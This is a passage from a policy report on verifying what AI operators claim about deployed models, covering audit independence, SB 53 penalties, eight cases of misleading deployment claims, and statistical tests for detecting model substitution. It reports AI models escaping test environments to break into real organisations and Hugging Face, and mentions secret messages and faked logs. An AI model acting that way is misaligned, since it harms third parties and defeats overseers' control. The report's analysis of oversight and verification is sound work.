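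Money is also a problem, even when an assessor charges no fee. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models to investigate that attack. OpenAI supplied the access for free, and the model METR used for the analysis came from the same family as the attackers. METR doesn't appear to have gone easy on OpenAI, since its findings about secret messages and faked logs were unflattering. But an assessor that needs this much computing from the company it is investigating can go only as far as that company allows.

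Companies don't always control what outside auditors conclude. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the report. Readers can therefore trust that METR wrote what it believed, though they can't see all the evidence behind it. AVERI went further by taking no compensation for its DeepMind audit, MINT Research notes.

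Even a fully independent auditor would lack the tools for some of the work. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for AI audits and judge that the top two are not yet feasible. Only the highest level would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. At the lower levels, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them.

Lawmakers have put off requiring audits because the AI auditing industry is immature. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits, but only from 2030, to give what the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The legislature then dropped the requirement. California has since passed a law to certify auditors, SB 813, but Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that it doesn't require developers to hire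 them. The problem is partly circular, since legislators hesitate to require audits when there are few auditors, and there are few auditors because hardly anyone has to buy an audit.

### The case for "trust but verify"

There is also a serious argument that relying on companies is the right way to start. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, set out this approach as "trust but verify". SB 53 put it into law, and New York and Illinois followed. Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend it most fully in *Trust but Verify* (2026).

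Singer and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that detailed rules written today may lock in practices that don't work, but if governments wait for better evidence, serious harm may come first. Because companies have much of the expertise needed to manage the risks, Singer and colleagues argue that the state should let them design their own safeguards and require them to disclose the evidence, while government bodies keep the ability to verify it. The disclosures would then help lawmakers write better rules.

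This design has the advantage of making the company commit itself in writing. Once an operator has said that filter F is running, an employee can contradict it if F is off, and a prosecutor can sue, provided the statement falls under the ban on false statements. The state can also start collecting statements long before it has the staff to inspect anything.

In NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a policy document from the US Commerce Department, the software industry's trade association BSA also warns that companies would examine themselves less thoroughly and find fewer problems if they had to publish their internal assessments. This is a plausible argument against publication, but an inspector could check an assessment without publishing it. NTIA accepted that internal evaluations were more mature than outside ones at the time, but still concluded that self-assessment was unlikely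 to be enough.

Tax collection works roughly the way Singer and colleagues have in mind. People declare their own income, the authorities check a minority of returns, and cheats pay penalties. But tax authorities also receive separate reports from employers and banks, so they can check many declarations against a second source without visiting anyone. AI regulators have no second source for most deployment claims.

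The main weakness of the argument is that California's system relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. Singer and colleagues say the approach empowers government to verify those claims, but SB 53 gives no agency the right to inspect a model. They acknowledge that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

California has some power to investigate once it suspects something. Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September 2026, and the state's Department of Justice is monitoring the wider industry's compliance, according to the department's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By then the attack on Hugging Face had been public for more than two months. In November California published proposals that included independent monitors inside AI companies,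 according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). These monitors would provide much of what verification now lacks.

### When would a false statement pay?

If the state checks only occasionally, the threat of punishment has to keep companies honest the rest of the time. A simple calculation shows how strong that threat is. Let $G$ be what the operator gains from a false statement, $F$ the penalty, and $p$ the probability that the state both discovers the falsehood and proves its case. Looking only at the money, the false statement pays when

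$$G > pF.$$

Proof matters because SB 53 excuses false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. If the state has a 20% chance of noticing a false statement and then a 50% chance of winning in court, the chance $p$ that it does both is 10%.

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. An earlier draft set the cap at $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The table shows how much an operator would have to gain from a false statement to break even. Its last column adds a hypothetical $50 million in lost business if the truth comes out.

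| Chance of discovery and proof | SB 53 cap ($1 million) | Earlier draft ($10 million) | SB 53 cap plus $50 million in lost business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 million | $10 million | $51 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $5 million | $25.5 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $1 million | $5.1 million |
| 1% | $10,000 | $100,000 | $510,000 |

A developer could easily gain more by lying than it would lose to the fine. Suppose that admitting filter F was off would force it to suspend its service for a week. Even a company at SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold would lose about $9.6 million in sales. If only a fifth of that was profit, the company would still save $1.9 million by lying. A single $1 million fine would not outweigh that gain even if inspections were certain to catch the lie.

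The state might be able to count several violations. SB 53 also penalises a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so a company that secretly switched off a filter its framework relied on could face at least two penalties. The law doesn't explain how to count repeated statements. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the vetoed SB 1047 would have set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that took $100 million of computing, those limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 sets no penalty for false claims that fall outside its ban, as claims about the location of chips usually would, though consumer-protection or securities law might still apply.

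Nobody knows the real value of $p$, but the New York City figures give a rough idea of how low it can be. If all 17 potential problems were real and included the one the department found, the department caught about 6% of the problems in documents it had read. A motivated attorney general investigating a handful of famous companies should do better, but would be looking for something inside a company's servers rather than on its website.

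As the last column of the table suggests, most of the deterrence probably comes from the fear of losing customers. This pressure can work quickly, but only after the public learns of a false statement. Anthropic agreed to make its hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 visible within about a day of the release, after a public outcry. But the public knew about the safeguard only because Anthropic had disclosed it, and a company that had kept quiet would have avoided the outcry for longer.

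Employees are the likeliest way for the truth to get out. Suppose an official check would expose a false statement with probability $c$, and that $k$ employees know about it, each of whom would independently report it with probability $w$. The chance that it comes out is then

$$p = 1-(1-c)(1-w)^k.$$

If official checks have a 5% chance of exposing a deception and each employee who knows about it has a 2% chance of reporting it, the total chance of exposure is 37% when 20 employees know and 11% when three do. With $51 million at stake and proof certain, as in the table's top row, the company's expected loss is about $19 million with 20 knowing employees and $5 million with three. A company that meant to deceive would therefore try to limit how many people know. This might not be difficult, since an engineer who knows that filter F is off may not know what the company told the regulator.

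SB 53 makes reporting somewhat safer by barring retaliation against employees who report violations of the act to the attorney general and by requiring large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel. But these protections cover only employees whose jobs deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, and the legislature removed contractors from the bill. Reports to the attorney general are also exempt from the public records law, so a report might not damage the company's reputation unless the state sues or someone talks to the press.

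Penalties have less effect on an operator that doesn't know its statement is false. The good-faith exception gives the operator some reason to check, because a statement made without checking might not count as reasonable. But the exception can also discourage more thorough checking, because an operator that finds an error can no longer repeat its old statement in good faith.

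## When have statements about deployed AI systems been wrong?

Between 2023 and 2026, at least eight episodes came to light in which an operator's account of its AI system was false, misleading or impossible to tie to a particular version. In most, the operator seems to have made a mistake or a routine change, but in three it probably knew its account would mislead people.

### A different model under the same name

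Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and let anyone download its weights. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reported that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models using Elo, a chess rating system in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. Readers would naturally expect the downloadable model to be about as good as the score indicated.

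They got a different version from the one on LMArena, which Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. AI researchers spotted this in the small print of Meta's documentation, according to a news report that the AI Incident Database reposted. Two days after the release, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a model customised to please human voters. In the same statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced on a programming blog, LMArena said it would publish more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and test the downloadable version. That version ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in TechEDT's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

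Meta knew which version it had submitted, so this was neither an accident nor drift. Calling it a lie is probably too strong, though, because the announcement mentioned an experimental version and the entry's name included the word "Experimental". According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, LMArena's rules also did not specifically forbid customised models. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, was blunter in a Financial Times interview summarised by The Decoder, saying that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to found a startup and gave a bleak assessment of Meta's AI work in general, but these remarks are consistent with Meta's small print.

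Meta also had many versions to choose from. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of LMArena, identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4. LMArena let some companies withdraw scores they didn't like. If all 27 variants were equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. A company that published only that score would overstate its model's performance without tuning anything.

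The site, now called Arena, has a stricter policy as of April 2026. A company that tests a model there before release must confirm in writing that it intends to release the identical model, and Arena removes the entry if it finds a difference. Although this response to a misleading statement relies on another statement from the company, it helps because a company can no longer say that the rules were unclear.

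Customers of unofficial resellers can't be sure that the model they pay for comes from the company whose name is on it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated these resellers' services, which they call shadow APIs. The services sell access to models such as GPT-5 through the reseller's own accounts, don't document where that access comes from, and get around the developers' country restrictions. They claim to provide the same output as the official service.

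Zhang and colleagues found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. They started with papers from two 2024 conferences, where 21 of the 92 projects that called a language model through an API used at least one shadow service. Fifteen of the 17 services belonged to individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, so a cheated customer would have trouble holding anyone responsible.

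The team then bought access to eight models from each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in all (connections sold under a particular model's name). It ran a fingerprint test on each endpoint, comparing its answers to chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 best matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but their answers were unusually far from the official model's answers.

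| Model on sale | Best match at service A | Best match at service E | Best match at service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Correct | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Correct |
| GPT-5-mini | Correct | Correct | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Correct | Correct | Correct |
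| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Correct | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Correct | DeepSeek-Chat |

Six of the 11 mismatches look like simple cheating, because the apparent substitute was a much smaller model or lacked the reasoning mode that the customer had paid for. But four endpoints matched a newer or larger model than the one advertised, which is harder to explain as cheating. Service A may still have profited from one of these mismatches, since it charged about seven times the official price for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

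Chance can't explain all 11 mismatches. When Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints of their own, the test wrongly flagged honest ones only 3% of the time. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one false alarm. However, the honest endpoints in this trial served only GPT-5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-Reasoner, so the trial didn't measure how often the test mistakes a genuine GPT-5-mini for GPT-5.

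The match between GPT-5 and GLM-4-9B, a small open model, is also hard to believe. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, the two services with this match scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5. Qwen2.5-7B, which is nearly as large as GLM-4-9B, scored 3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score close to the real model on standard tests, but a gap this small seems to need another explanation. The fingerprint may have been wrong, or the services may have sent different requests to different models.

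For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fingerprint matched the right model at all three services, but accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 83.82% on Google's own service to about 37% at each of them. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers had switched off or sharply cut the model's reasoning to save money. If so, the claim about the model's identity was true, and its configuration caused the drop in accuracy.

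Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint is evidence of which model answered but does not prove it. A mismatch also doesn't show what the reseller intended, since some resellers may have been cheated by their own suppliers. The results cover only three of the 17 services, between September and December 2025. Because the audit compared resellers against the official services, it could not have detected a developer substituting models in its own service.

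Four of the 17 services had shut down by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing. The researchers had not contacted any of the resellers, so their audit probably didn't cause the closures. Other sellers have begun to display badges saying "model verification passed", and new websites offer to test an endpoint for substitution.

### Errors the operator had not noticed

Three bugs affected Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025, though customers had little reason to think that anything had changed since July, and Anthropic didn't think so either. Anthropic's stated aim was for users to get answers of the same quality whichever type of chip handled their request. A routing error was already sending some requests to the wrong servers when two more bugs appeared on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other could make the software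 exclude the most probable next token.

Users began to complain about the problems in early August, but Anthropic could not tell these complaints from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users had not reported.

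The complaints were contradictory because each bug affected different platforms at different rates. The routing was also "sticky": if a customer's first request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests would probably go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. An outside tester who ran a single session could easily have found nothing wrong, or found nearly every answer affected.

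The error rate also depended on where a customer had bought access. On Anthropic's own service, the routing error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, but it peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud. An audit on Google Cloud would almost certainly have missed the error while Anthropic's direct customers were getting worse answers.

Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished deploying the fix to its own service and Google Cloud by 16 September. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers. Without its voluntary postmortem, outsiders would have had little information beyond conflicting complaints.

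Anthropic's second error concerned test machines, not a product. To measure how well its models can hack, Anthropic has them attack fictional companies in exercises. It told the models that they had no internet access, but some of the machines did have it, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments it was using, had misunderstood each other about the setup, and neither knew that the machines were online. In six test runs, models got onto the internet and broke into the systems of three real organisations.

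Anthropic found this out itself, but only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs, and within another day it had identified all six, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

An auditor sampling those records at random would have had to read about 55,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the six runs. Checking the claim directly would have been far easier, because trying to open a website from one of the misconfigured machines would have shown within seconds that it was online. Anthropic acknowledges that carefully checking the internet connections beforehand would have helped expose the problem sooner.

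Anthropic's disclosure later proved incomplete. Anthropic had delegated its search to AI agents for speed, and the search missed records from other machines that were also online. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found these records in August while assembling material for METR's planned review of the incidents. The records included evidence of a fourth break-in, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

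Anthropic had no obvious reason to report three break-ins and hide a fourth, so the omission looks like an honest mistake. It came to light while the company was preparing to show its records to outside reviewers, which suggests that preparing for a review can itself reveal errors. METR's agreement initially runs for eight weeks and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators.

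### Changes under a fixed name

In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI had updated the model but kept the name shown to users, which implied that they were still using the same model. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, OpenAI withdrew the update within four days and explained that its training had given too much weight to users' short-term approval. OpenAI hadn't made a false statement in the ordinary sense, since it was free to decide what "GPT-4o" meant. But researchers who had tested the model a week earlier could not tell whether their results still applied.

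Something similar happened to Claude Code over a longer period in the spring of 2026. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the tool's default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users had found it too slow. On 26 March it introduced a bug that made Claude keep discarding its earlier reasoning in sessions resumed after an hour's break. The instruction to be less wordy followed in April. Users complained that the tool had become less intelligent and more forgetful, and Anthropic had reversed all three changes by 20 April.

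These changes included both drift and error. Anthropic had told users about the new default in a message inside the product, but its code reviews and automated tests had not caught the bug. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, none of the three changes affected the API. An EU official who tested the same models through the API that spring would have found nothing wrong, even though many people were using them through a tool that had got worse.

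In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings under the EU's Digital Services Act, and a bipartisan group of US state attorneys general demanded that xAI fix the problem. But Ristea and Mavroudis, who rely on press coverage, write that it is still unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version xAI deployed to stop them.

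Their account doesn't establish that xAI misled anyone, but the missing version history makes the repair difficult for an outside investigator to check. If Grok now refuses a request that it fulfilled in December, the investigator can't tell whether xAI retrained the model, added a filter or changed an instruction, though xAI may know from its own records. The difference matters because a filter might protect users of one app and leave another app exposed.

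Ristea and Mavroudis also measured how often a system changes while its name stays the same. They used OpenAI's version markers, which the company calls system fingerprints. Despite the name, these are unrelated to the tests that Zhang and colleagues ran, because OpenAI writes the markers itself. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 markers, or 11,600 for each of six model names. They always sent the same prompt with the same settings from the same account, in batches of 100, with about two batches a day for each name.

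| Model name | Kind of name | Distinct markers | Share of answers with the most common marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Dated version | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Dated version | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Dated version | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Dated version | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |

The four dated names are supposed to be fixed versions, yet each had at least 37 markers in two months. According to OpenAI's documentation, the marker identifies the whole backend configuration that handled the request, which includes the serving software and hardware as well as the weights. The marker might change when OpenAI installs a software update or sends a request to a different group of servers, even if the weights stay the same, so the number of markers doesn't show that OpenAI kept changing the models.

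The high marker counts also make changes to the machinery a more likely explanation. If every marker stood for a new set of weights, OpenAI would have served 223 different models under the name "gpt-4.1" in about 60 days. It has no plausible reason to do that with a model that was already a year old.

The markers seem to carry some information about the model. The alias "gpt-4o" shared 121 of its 137 markers with the August 2024 snapshot, the version it pointed to according to OpenAI's documentation. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared no markers with any other name. A sudden switch to a completely new set of markers might therefore be worth investigating, even though a single change means little.

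Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the marker can't serve as a stable reference for an audit, and their data support this. Their broader conclusion, that even the dated snapshots aren't stable enough, is less well supported, because counting markers doesn't show whether any of the systems behind them differed materially. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated, and its newer API omits it, so customers are losing even this limited information.

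### An incomplete account to regulators

The clearest case of an operator giving regulators a misleading account of an AI system involves a driverless car. The account concerned what the system had done, not which system was running. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

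When Cruise's staff met state and federal officials the next day, they discussed the collision but did not mention the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety agency, also left it out. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver.

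Cruise insisted it had shown the department the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had planned to play the video without explaining it. Internet problems interrupted playback in some meetings, and nobody told the officials what they had missed. Bad luck therefore played some part in the first omission, but not in the written reports. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal agency a $1.5 million penalty. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and agreed to a further $500,000 fine.

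Quinn Emanuel also found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials. If 100 employees each had an independent 2% chance of telling a regulator, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would do so. Yet the Department of Motor Vehicles heard about it from another agency. Many of the employees probably assumed that their colleagues had already told the officials everything, which is a reason not to count on whistleblowers even when many people know a secret.

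The regulators in this case had advantages that an AI regulator usually lacks. They knew a crash had happened, a camera had recorded it, and two agencies could compare what Cruise had told each of them. If an operator leaves a second model out of its declaration, officials have no crash to ask about or video to request.

### Who noticed first

Outsiders were the first to notice six of the eight problems. Researchers found the Maverick discrepancy and the mismatches in the shadow APIs. Users noticed the faults in Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Code and the change in GPT-4o, and public reports exposed Grok's images. Regulators uncovered Cruise's omission. Anthropic was the only operator to find a problem itself. It discovered that its test machines were online, but it looked only after another company's disclosure. This count treats the shadow-API audit as one case and leaves out the study of OpenAI's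 markers, which did not identify a false statement.

Users of Sonnet 4, Claude Code and GPT-4o could tell that something was wrong, but identifying the problem required the operator's own records. Outsiders worked out what had happened with Maverick without Meta's help only because Meta's documentation described the difference.

These eight cases can't show what share of all deployment claims are false, because nobody knows how many such claims operators have made, and the known cases are the ones that somebody happened to notice and publish. Three of the eight involve Anthropic, but that may be because it publishes detailed accounts of its failures, rather than because it makes more errors than other companies.

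The list also favours problems that customers can see. Customers complain when a model gets worse at programming, but they wouldn't notice a false claim about the number of chips at a site, because it wouldn't change the model's answers. None of the eight cases concerns hardware, although American prosecutors have accused exporters of lying about where AI chips were going. Competent deception is probably the most underrepresented problem, because it can take outsiders years to detect, as it did when Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for its diesel cars.

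Such differences in visibility can badly distort estimates of how common each kind of false statement is. Suppose that operators made 100 honest errors and told 100 lies, and that outsiders discovered half of the errors but only 5% of the lies. The public would know about 50 errors and five lies, and might conclude that errors were ten times as common as lies.

Zhang and colleagues' figure of 45.83% is closer to a real rate, because they tested every endpoint in a defined group, whether or not anyone had complained about it. But they chose the three services partly for their popularity, in an unregulated market where most sellers hide their identity, so the figure can't be applied to OpenAI or Google. To estimate how often the large developers' claims are false, someone would have to check a random sample of those claims, with enough access to recognise a false one.

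## Can outside testing show which model is answering?

Anyone with an account can question a hosted model, so the cheapest way to check a deployment claim is to compare the service's answers with those of the model the operator names. In this kind of black-box test, the tester sees only inputs and outputs and doesn't need the operator's help. Several recent tests cost less than a dollar each. They are good at detecting a service that always answers with a different model, but much less reliable when the operator uses a different model for only a few answers, or keeps the model and changes its settings.

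### Comparing two distributions

Serving software normally picks tokens at random according to the model's probabilities, so two different answers to the same prompt don't show that they came from different models. The tester has to compare two probability distributions, and she can learn about each only by collecting samples.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, set this up as a hypothesis test. Let $P_{\text{named}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the named model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $P_{\text{served}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the service gives it. The tester chooses between two hypotheses:

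$$H_0:\ P_{\text{served}}(y\mid x)=P_{\text{named}}(y\mid x)\ \text{ for every prompt } x$$

$$H_1:\ P_{\text{served}}(y\mid x)\neq P_{\text{named}}(y\mid x)\ \text{ for some prompt } x$$

The tester starts by assuming $H_0$, that the operator is honest, and rejects it only if her samples would be very unlikely under that assumption. The false-alarm rate, usually set at 5%, is the chance that she rejects $H_0$ when the operator is honest. The power is the chance that she rejects it when the operator has substituted another model. A test whose power is also 5% is worthless, because it flags honest and dishonest operators equally often.

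### From asking the model's name to comparing its text

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. When Cai and colleagues did this with four open models, the answers identified at most the model's family and developer. The models correctly answered questions about details such as size or precision less than 5% of the time. An operator can also change the answer with one line in the system prompt. Even without such a line, a model may misidentify itself. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, list 14 models that gave a false identity, including Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which answered that it was GPT-4, probably because these models were trained on text written by other chatbots.

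A tester can instead train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to recognise a model by its style. Earlier researchers had told different models apart this way with about 98% accuracy, and larger from smaller models of the same series with about 80%. Quantizing a model, which compresses it, is one of the easiest ways for an operator to save money. Cai and colleagues tried the harder task of telling four models from quantized copies of themselves. They trained four kinds of classifier on 10,000 answers from each version. All 32 accuracy scores fell between 48.7% and 51.7%, so the classifiers did about as well as guessing, which would score 50%.

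Pasquini and colleagues looked for questions whose answers vary a lot between models but stay much the same when one model runs with a different system prompt or sampling setting. Asking about the size of the training set works well, because models tend to invent a figure and different models invent different ones. The tester sends eight such questions, and a trained program matches the answers to one of 42 known model versions. It picked the right version more than 95% of the time. The audit of shadow APIs relied on a fingerprint of this general kind. But because the program looks for the closest match, a compressed or lightly retrained copy of the named model will usually pass.

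Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use even simpler questions. Their five prompts ask the model to pick something from a short list, such as a number, a letter or a colour. How often each answer comes up differs from model to model. The tester asks each question 50 times and compares the answer counts with those from 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted service. A chi-squared test, the standard way to judge whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance, gives a result for each question, and the tester combines the five results into one.

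Miao and colleagues tried every pairing of 16 current models. For the four they studied most closely, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. A test of 250 requests cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. These results are for a service that uses a substitute model for every answer and otherwise has the same settings as the trusted service.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole passages of text. They measure the distance between two distributions with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which depends on a kernel $k$, a function that scores how alike two answers are. Their kernel lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. Let $y$ and $y'$ be independent answers from the named model, $P$, and let $z$ and $z'$ be independent answers from the service, $Q$.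 Then

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many such pairs. Suppose two answers from the named model agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service agree at 14, and one answer from each agree at 11. The MMD is $12+14-2\times 11=4$. If the two distributions were identical, all three averages would be equal and the MMD would be zero.

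With a limited number of samples, the estimate is almost never exactly zero, so the tester needs to know how large a value chance could produce. She finds out with a permutation test:

1. She calculates the MMD between her two sets of answers.
2. She mixes all the answers together, deals them at random into two new sets of the same sizes, and calculates the MMD again.
3. She repeats the shuffle, say, 1,000 times.
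4. She counts how often a shuffled MMD was at least as large as the real one.

If the operator is honest, the set an answer came from makes no difference, so the real value should look like any of the shuffled ones. If only 12 of the 1,000 shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 1.2%, and a tester working at the 5% level rejects $H_0$.

With ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of five models. It was much weaker at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that sold access to Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. They used a false-alarm rate of 1%, so 31 endpoints running the published weights would have produced fewer than one failure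 on average. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Unusual sampling settings could have produced that gap, so it doesn't show that Perplexity was serving another model. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed.

Testers can use the same distance on other kinds of output. *AgentProv* (2026) applies it to an AI agent's choices among tools.

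Some services also return the probability of each token in the answer. A tester who has her own copy of the weights can run the same text through it and compare the probabilities. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest of the software tests, because even a small change to the weights shifts the probabilities. A different chip or version of the serving software shifts them too, so the tester still has to decide how large a gap is suspicious. The operator can also prevent the test by withholding the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each step, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock returned none.

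A tester who has the weights can test the service without seeing its probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that, for each prompt, takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the tester's own copy. The tester then ranks the service's answer among the others using her copy's probabilities. If the operator is honest, the service's answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the ranks should be evenly spread over many prompts.

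### When only some answers come from the substitute

An operator can save money by sending part of its traffic to a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues simulated this by mixing answers from 70-billion-parameter Llama models with answers from quantized copies. When a fifth of the answers came from the copies, the MMD test's detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the copies.

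That is much worse than the 77.4% Gao and colleagues reported for essentially the same test. Their figure is a median over several kinds of change, including watermarks and 4-bit compression, which probably alter the text more than the 8-bit compression Cai and colleagues used. The gap still suggests that no single power figure describes the test, because its power depends heavily on which model the operator claims to run and what it runs instead.

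A simple example shows why partial substitution is hard to detect. Suppose a check flags 5% of answers from the advertised model and 50% of answers from the substitute. A tester sends 200 queries to an operator that substitutes 10% of its answers. An honest operator would produce $200\times 0.05=10$ flags on average. The substituting operator produces 19 on average, 9 from the 180 advertised-model answers and 10 from the 20 substituted ones. The honest operator's count varies by chance with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200\times 0.05\times 0.95}\approx 3.1$, so 19 is about 2.9 standard deviations above its average. If the tester concludes that an operator is substituting whenever she sees 16 or more flags, she will wrongly accuse an honest operator about 4% of the time and catch the substituting one about 80% of the time.

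If the operator substitutes only 2% of its answers, the expected flag rate is 5.9%, compared with 5% for an honest service. To put the expected count the same 2.9 standard deviations too high, the tester needs 5,000 queries. In general, if the check flags a share $a$ of honest answers and $q$ of substituted ones, and the operator substitutes a share $\varepsilon$, then an excess of $d$ standard deviations takes

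$$N=\frac{d^2\,a(1-a)}{\varepsilon^2\,(q-a)^2}$$

queries. With the figures above this comes to $2/\varepsilon^2$, so a share five times smaller takes 25 times as many queries.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) shows that the number of queries needed can rise more slowly. If the substitute sometimes gives answers that the named model practically never gives, a single such answer reveals the substitution. The tester then needs about $\ln(1/\delta)/(\varepsilon q)$ queries, where $\delta$ is the risk she accepts of missing the substitution. The table uses $q=50\%$ in both columns and $\delta=5\%$ in the last one.

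| Share of answers substituted | Queries needed if the check flags 5% of honest answers | Queries needed if it flags no honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 30 |
| 10% | 200 | 60 |
| 2% | 5,000 | 300 |
| 0.8% | 31,250 | 750 |
| 0.03% | 22 million | 20,000 |

Anthropic's routing error when it began and the hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5 have the two smallest shares. For the safeguard, even the last column understates how hard detection would be. The safeguard acted on requests for help with AI development, so a tester who asked about anything else could have sent any number of queries without triggering it.

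Zhang, Zhang and Qin built IRIS, a test that asks for random digits and strings and looks for patterns typical of each model in the answers. The tester first runs trials on known models to work out how many queries she will need. She fixes that number before contacting the suspect service, which also stops her from adding queries until she gets the verdict she expected. In a simulation with answers from 17 commercial and open models, IRIS detected 30% substitution 85% of the time with 80 queries, and gave false alarms 1.7% of the time. It also estimated the substituted share to within about four percentage points. These figures leave out 54 of the 272 model pairs, which were too hard to tell apart.

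### Honest services also differ from one another

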